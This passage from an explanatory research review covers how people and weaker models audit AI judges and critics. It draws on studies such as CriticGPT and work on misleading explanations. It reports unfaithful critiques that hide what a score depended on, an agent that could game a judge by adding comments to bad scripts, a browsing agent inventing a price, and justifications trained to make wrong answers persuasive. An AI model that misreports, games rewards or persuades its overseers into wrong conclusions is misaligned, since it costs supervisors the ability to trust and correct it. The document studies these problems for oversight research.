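| Reward used by Wang, Liu and colleagues | 65.9 | 66.6 |
| Reward used by Wang, Wang and colleagues | 66.3 | 67.2 |
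| EnGRICH | 69.2 | 70.3 |

Neither earlier method clearly beat a reward for the verdict alone. The first was at a disadvantage, though, because it could use only the 12,000 examples with human critiques, while the verdict-only judge had 60,000. It still matched that judge on Qwen3-4B, which is a respectable result with a fifth of the data.

EnGRICH gained about 3 points over the verdict-only reward. It trains a second model to write a checklist of what a good critique of each pair should cover, and rewards the judge according to how much of the checklist its critique gets right. If all of the judge's attempts on a pair reach the wrong verdict, the judge is given the checklist and the points one attempt missed, then tries again. The checklist model continues to train alongside the judge.

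Removing parts of this system from the Gemma judge shows that critique quality and accuracy don't always move together. Without the reward for the critique, average accuracy fell to 68.2%, and the share of right verdicts that had unreliable critiques rose from 17% to 26%. Stopping the checklist writer from learning instead lowered accuracy more, to 66.7%, but raised that share less, to 23%.

Better reasons can therefore lead to better verdicts, but the effect depends heavily on the training method. The same training might help less with predicting a step's value, because a person's explanation of why one finished answer is better than another contains little about whether a particular agent will recover from a crash.

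### Auditing a judge by its critiques

A flawed critique is a useful warning but not a reliable sign that the verdict is wrong. On the HelpSteer3 preference data, the larger *R-Align* judge was right 76% of the time, and right with matching reasons 54% of the time. The other 22% of verdicts that were right had different reasons, and 24% of all verdicts were wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues found that wrong verdicts almost always come with flawed critiques. If that holds here, a supervisor who set aside every verdict with a flawed critique would catch nearly all the errors, but almost half of the verdicts set aside would be right.

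This assumes that the supervisor can recognise a flawed critique, which isn't easy even for strong models. On 49 critiques that Wang, Wang and colleagues had labelled, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 73% correctly by itself and 92% when it could compare each critique's main arguments with a human critique. GPT-5 mini classified 49% and 86% correctly. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that automated audits will often need a human critique of the same item.

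Even a critique that matches a person's reasons may be unfaithful. Suppose the refund judge correctly scores step B at 0.8 because the agent wrote a confident summary, while the critique cites the agent's record of repairing crashes. A supervisor checks the record, finds that it is good and trusts the judge, without discovering that the score depended on the summary. When the agent later writes an equally confident summary of a step it can't recover from, the judge scores that step highly too.

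Instead of relying on a judge's own account, researchers can examine its internal states. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 judges on pairs in which the worse answer looks better. The judges' verdicts agreed with people 46% of the time, but small classifiers trained on their internal states agreed 85% of the time, or 69% after the researchers removed the influence of length and other surface features. When judges scored one answer at a time against a rubric, which is closer to judging a step, the classifiers had no advantage. Mukherjee and Sitaram also changed verdicts by editing the internal states, but they caution that this doesn't establish which information a judge used to reach its original verdict.

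## Whether critiques help people catch mistakes

A critique can help a person find mistakes even if writing it did not make the judge more accurate. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022). They trained a language model to summarise one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, and to criticise such summaries. They then asked paid reviewers to list every flaw they could find in a summary. In half of the conditions, the reviewers also saw up to eight of the model's critiques and could adopt any of them with a click.

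Reviewers who saw a model's critiques found about 50% more flaws and took only slightly longer. They found at least one flaw in 78% of model-written summaries with critiques, compared with 54% without. But most of the flaws they listed with this help came from the critiques, and they edited few of the critiques they used, so they might simply have accepted false criticisms.

Saunders and colleagues had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. Other reviewers found that flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them. The summary writers accepted a similar share of the reported flaws as valid, 73% without critiques and 71% with them. So the extra flaws found with critiques were mostly real, although many were minor. Even with critiques, reviewers missed more than half of the planted flaws.

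### What a model can detect but not explain

The same model could also answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a summary had flaws, and Saunders and colleagues used the probability it gave to "yes" as a direct score. To compare this score with the written critiques, they chose between two summaries for each question, using either the direct score or a person's judgment of how serious the flaw described in each critique was. If choosing by the direct score gives better summaries, the model is detecting something that its critiques leave out.

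The direct score did better than the critiques on summaries and a logic puzzle, but worse on addition and reading comprehension. On summaries, the gap stayed about the same as models grew, even though larger models wrote more helpful critiques. The critiques did worse there even though a person checked them, an advantage the direct score didn't have.

Saunders and colleagues suggest one way this could happen. The model may recognise the writing style of a person whose summaries tend to have flaws, and mark a summary down without finding a flaw in it. A step judge could learn similar patterns. If the refund agent's scripts fail more often when they lack comments, a direct scorer can learn to mark down scripts without comments. A critique-first judge can learn this too, but its critique may not mention comments.

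A supervisor who overruled every low score without a stated flaw would discard some accurate forecasts. Trusting such scores is also risky, because an agent in training could exploit the pattern by adding comments to bad scripts, and the supervisor could not tell from the critique.

### CriticGPT

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to computer code. CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, reads a question and the code ChatGPT wrote in reply. It quotes parts of the code and comments on what is wrong with them.

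Training a critic is hard when nobody knows which criticisms are right, so McAleese and colleagues paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in ChatGPT's code and describe each one as if they had found it in a review. The contractors also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code on whether each caught the planted bug, left out anything serious, or contained invented bugs or trivial complaints, and gave each critique an overall rating. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the overall ratings, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored highly.

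Training on human ratings could teach a critic to be persuasive instead of right. The planted bugs reduce this danger because the raters know what a good critique should find. Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse in automated tests.

A critique that makes more claims is more likely to catch a given bug, but also more likely to include an invented one. McAleese and colleagues control this trade-off with a search. They make the model start a comment by quoting some of the code, sample four continuations, keep the two that the reward model scores highest, and repeat. From the 28 critiques this produces, they choose the one with the highest value of

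reward model score + w × number of quoted passages.

A larger weight w selects longer critiques, which report more real problems and more false ones. The team didn't know which value of w would help reviewers most.

Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, and over 80% of the time on planted bugs. CriticGPT also caught many more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience and typically spent about 50 minutes on each piece of code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote shorter reviews, and partly because they didn't know some of the software libraries.

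These preferences come from raters who had a description of the bug. The preferences are good evidence that CriticGPT finds real bugs, but a supervisor who doesn't know about the bug may find it harder to tell a real criticism from an invented one.

In a more direct test, human-machine teams were formed by giving contractors CriticGPT's critique and letting them delete, edit or add comments. The teams wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors working alone, though no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. Their critiques contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints than CriticGPT's, but more than those of contractors working alone. At every search setting, CriticGPT raised more false alarms than the teams for the same coverage. People can therefore filter out some bad criticisms, but not all.

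McAleese and colleagues also ran CriticGPT on answers in ChatGPT's training data that a first reviewer had rated flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, another reviewer read the answer together with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. In a separate run without critiques, second reviewers gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that had been rated flawless.

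The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all the answers, reviewers would have found problems in 6% of the total. CriticGPT would then have saved them three quarters of the reading without increasing the number of problems they found. The critiques may also have persuaded some reviewers to lower a fair rating. In about three quarters of the flagged answers, the critique didn't lead reviewers to lower the rating substantially.

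McAleese and colleagues used short code that fitted in a single file and did not study bugs spread across many lines. They describe the rate of invented bugs and trivial complaints as still quite high. They also did not test whether critiques help people check a numerical score or supervise an agent through a long task.

### Checking the work and checking the score

In both OpenAI studies, people used critiques to check the work. Someone supervising a step judge may also need to check the judge's score, and a critique that helps them check the work can mislead them about the score. In the refund example, the critique about the misspelled column would count as a success by CriticGPT's standards because the bug is real, but it makes a score that is far too low look justified.

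Studies of how people use AI explanations are closer to auditing a score, because participants must decide whether to accept a model's verdict. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people whether difficult factual claims were true. Some saw only the claim, some saw passages from Wikipedia, and some saw a short explanation by ChatGPT that included its verdict.

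| What people saw | All claims | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Wikipedia passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| ChatGPT's explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

ChatGPT's explanations raised overall accuracy as much as the passages did, and they saved time. But when ChatGPT was wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people who had no help. This doesn't show in overall accuracy because ChatGPT was right on 78% of the claims. When people saw ChatGPT's arguments on both sides, they followed its mistakes less often, but they were no more accurate overall than people who read the passages.

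Nobody in that experiment saw ChatGPT's verdict without an explanation, so the verdict alone may have persuaded participants. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included a condition in which participants saw the AI's answer without an explanation. They gave 125 high school graduates DeepSeek R1's answers to hard science and mathematics questions from an Indian entrance exam. Half of the answers were wrong, and the participants mostly couldn't solve the questions themselves.

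| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Answer and a defence of it | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Answer and the model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Answer and a summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| Answer and arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Reading a defence of the answer, or the full reasoning, led people to accept more right answers but did not help them reject wrong ones. Palod and colleagues conclude that only arguments on both sides helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this is less clear than they suggest, because people who read the full reasoning were just as accurate overall, at 60.4%, as those who read arguments on both sides. Each percentage in the table is based on only about 100 judgements, so the fall in wrong answers accepted from 54% to 47% could easily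 be chance.

People could not reliably tell which explanations helped them. They called the defence helpful 83% of the time and the full reasoning helpful 57% of the time. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% of them correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly.

### An audit of 100 scores

Suppose a judge has scored 100 steps, and 20 of the scores are wrong, meaning too far from the step's true value to be useful. A supervisor reviews every score and accepts or rejects it. The table assumes that the supervisor accepts right and wrong scores as often as Palod and colleagues' participants accepted right and wrong answers.

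| What the supervisor sees | Wrong scores caught, out of 20 | Right scores rejected, out of 80 | Total mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only | 9 | 32 | 43 |
| Score and a critique defending it | 8 | 21 | 33 |
| Score and the judge's full reasoning | 9 | 20 | 31 |
| Score and arguments on both sides | 11 | 26 | 35 |

The total number of mistakes includes both wrong scores the supervisor accepts and right scores the supervisor rejects. With a critique that defends the score, the supervisor rejects 11 fewer right scores but also catches one fewer wrong score. Critiques therefore make this supervisor more accurate overall, but they don't improve the audit's main purpose, which is to catch wrong scores.

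This supervisor would make only 20 mistakes by accepting all 100 scores without reading anything, fewer than in any row, and so should not overrule the judge. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because half the answers that Palod and colleagues' participants saw were wrong, and a supervisor who knew that most scores were right would probably accept more of them.

Critiques look more useful if the supervisor responds to a rejected score by running rollouts, since rejecting a correct score then only wastes computation. With the judge's full reasoning, the supervisor would catch nine errors by running rollouts on 29 steps, compared with 41 steps to catch the same number with scores alone.

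Explanations can help people catch errors when they make the reasoning easier to check. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test. Those who saw only a model's prediction got 48.5% right, while those who also saw a language model's explanation got 72.5% right and more often reached the right answer when the prediction was wrong. Explanations written by experts raised accuracy only to 55.5%. Readers may have been able to check the model's argument against the question because LSAT questions usually contain everything needed to answer them. A forecast that an agent will recover from a crash, however, depends on facts about the agent that the step doesn't show.

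### A measure of legibility

Simple accuracy is a poor measure of legibility. In the audit of 100 scores, a supervisor who accepted everything would be right 80% of the time, however misleading the critiques were. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, propose a measure that avoids this. Raters first judge an answer without its justification and then judge it with the justification. The measure sorts the answers into four groups and finds the share that raters judge correctly in each group once they have the justification:

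- v₁: wrong answers that raters accepted without the justification
- v₂: wrong answers that raters rejected without it
- v₃: right answers that raters rejected without it
- v₄: right answers that raters accepted without it

legibility = (v₁ + v₂ + v₃ + v₄)/4

A rater who accepts everything gets 0, 0, 1 and 1, for a score of 0.5, the same as guessing. A justification scores well only if it leads raters to correct mistaken first impressions and keep correct ones. The same formula would work for a step judge if "right" meant, for example, that the score given to a step was within 0.2 of a rollout estimate based on many runs.

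Zhu and colleagues tested 19 students on competition mathematics. The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one. The difference is about four judgements out of 152, which is too small to show that justifications did harm, but they also didn't appear to help people who could already check the answers. Language models answering without reasoning improved from 55% to 85% when given the justification.

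The team then used language models as raters in larger tests, where errors by more accurate models tended to be harder to detect. Training on human preferences also seemed to make justifications for wrong answers more convincing. For one model on school mathematics, raters' success on wrong answers they had first accepted fell from 72% to 60% after this training. The model raters agreed only moderately with the students, so the results may not fully apply to people.

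Adding outside information to justifications helped, but changing their style or adding expressions of confidence didn't. For mathematics, Zhu and colleagues compared a solution with other attempts at the same problem and rewrote the justification to point out inconsistencies. Similarly, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but inconsistencies in the explanations reduced reliance on wrong ones. A step judge that samples several critiques could therefore show a supervisor where the critiques disagree, instead of only averaging the scores.

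### Showing the evidence without the verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, came closest to testing how people audit a judge. At Google DeepMind, they built an AI system that searches the web and judges whether sentences written by Gemini are accurate. They showed human raters different parts of its output. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the system had low confidence. The system's verdicts were right on 60.5% of these, and unassisted raters were right on about 69%.

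When raters saw the system's verdict with its reasoning and evidence, their accuracy rose to 86% on sentences the system had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than without help. The verdict alone did not cause a significant drop, so the added text seems to have made a wrong verdict more persuasive.

Showing raters only search results and quotations from them worked best. When the system was right, raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help. Showing two opposing cases neither helped nor hurt, whereas arguments on both sides gave some benefit in Palod and colleagues' study.

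The advantage disappeared as the raters gained experience. In a later round, their unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. Evidence alone no longer helped with the low-confidence sentences, and the full output with the system's confidence now made raters less accurate. A developer who tests critiques only once, on new supervisors, could keep using them after they start making those supervisors less accurate.

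Another approach is to have someone criticise the critique. *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (2025) reports that this helped in experiments with people, and suggests that it shifts their attention from details to general principles. This approach may help less with judging a step's value, which often depends on a detail such as how this agent handles error messages.

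### Weaker models as readers

A developer may use a weaker but more trusted model, not a person, to audit a judge. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, presented at the ACL conference on language processing, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had language models judge answers to factual questions with and without the reasoning that had produced them. Qwen3-8B wrote the answers covered in the table below, and only 23.2% of them were right. Tu and colleagues report errors as shares of all answers, which the table converts to shares of the wrong or right answers.

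| Model judging the answers | Wrong accepted, answer only | Wrong accepted, with reasoning | Right rejected, answer only | Right rejected, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% | 86% | 16% | 4% |
| Llama 3 70B | 58% | 74% | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 29% | 11% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% | 23% | 9% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% | 8% | 9% | 44% |

The weaker models accepted many more wrong answers when they could read the reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 used it to catch errors, but they also rejected many more right answers, perhaps because they found faults in reasoning that still led to the right answer. When DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning, every model was more likely to accept them.

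Fluency was part of the reason. When Tu and colleagues inserted true but irrelevant sentences at the start of the reasoning, GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 49% to 18%, although the answers hadn't changed. Judges that look at images have a similar weakness. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found that ordinary plausible explanations shifted their verdicts about as much as deliberate persuasion.

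These models read the answerer's own reasoning, which argues for the answer, and gave their verdicts without reasoning first. They might be misled less often if they read a critique that looks for faults, or if they could reason before giving a verdict. Still, the results suggest that developers should not use a weak model to audit a stronger judge by reading its critiques unless they have measured how often the weak model accepts wrong scores.

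### Long agent tasks and forecasts

Finding errors in an agent's work is hard even when the task is finished. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies, each with 12 people, of an agent that uses a web browser. In one task, the agent had to compare the prices of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. It often couldn't find the youth price and made one up. This happened in six runs, and only three participants noticed.

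In the second study, participants reviewed finished runs with three kinds of summary. They recognised 39% of wrong results with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between summaries, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who missed errors often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable, and a well-written critique could mislead them in the same way.

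The third study tested an interface built around requirements and assumptions. It helped people find errors faster but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy. When they missed an error, they were more confident than users of the original interface that the agent was right.

No published study appears to have tested whether critiques help people audit forecasts of step value. The results above may not carry over, because reviewing a forecast means judging what the agent will do next rather than looking for an error in finished work. If a critique claims that the refund agent usually repairs crashes, the reviewer can't confirm it from the script. Jain and colleagues' results suggest giving the reviewer evidence, in this case records of what the agent did after earlier crashes.

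To test this, an experimenter could show reviewers an unfinished task and a judge's score, with a critique, with records of past runs, or with neither. The reviewers would say whether the score was too high, too low or about right, and the experimenter would compare their answers with rollout estimates. Such a study would have to be larger than most of those above. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 46% to 60% in the share of wrong scores caught, it would need about 200 judgements of wrong scores in each group, or about 1,000 judgements per group overall if one score in five is wrong. But many reviewers can judge the same steps, so the experimenter would need only one set of rollouts for each step.
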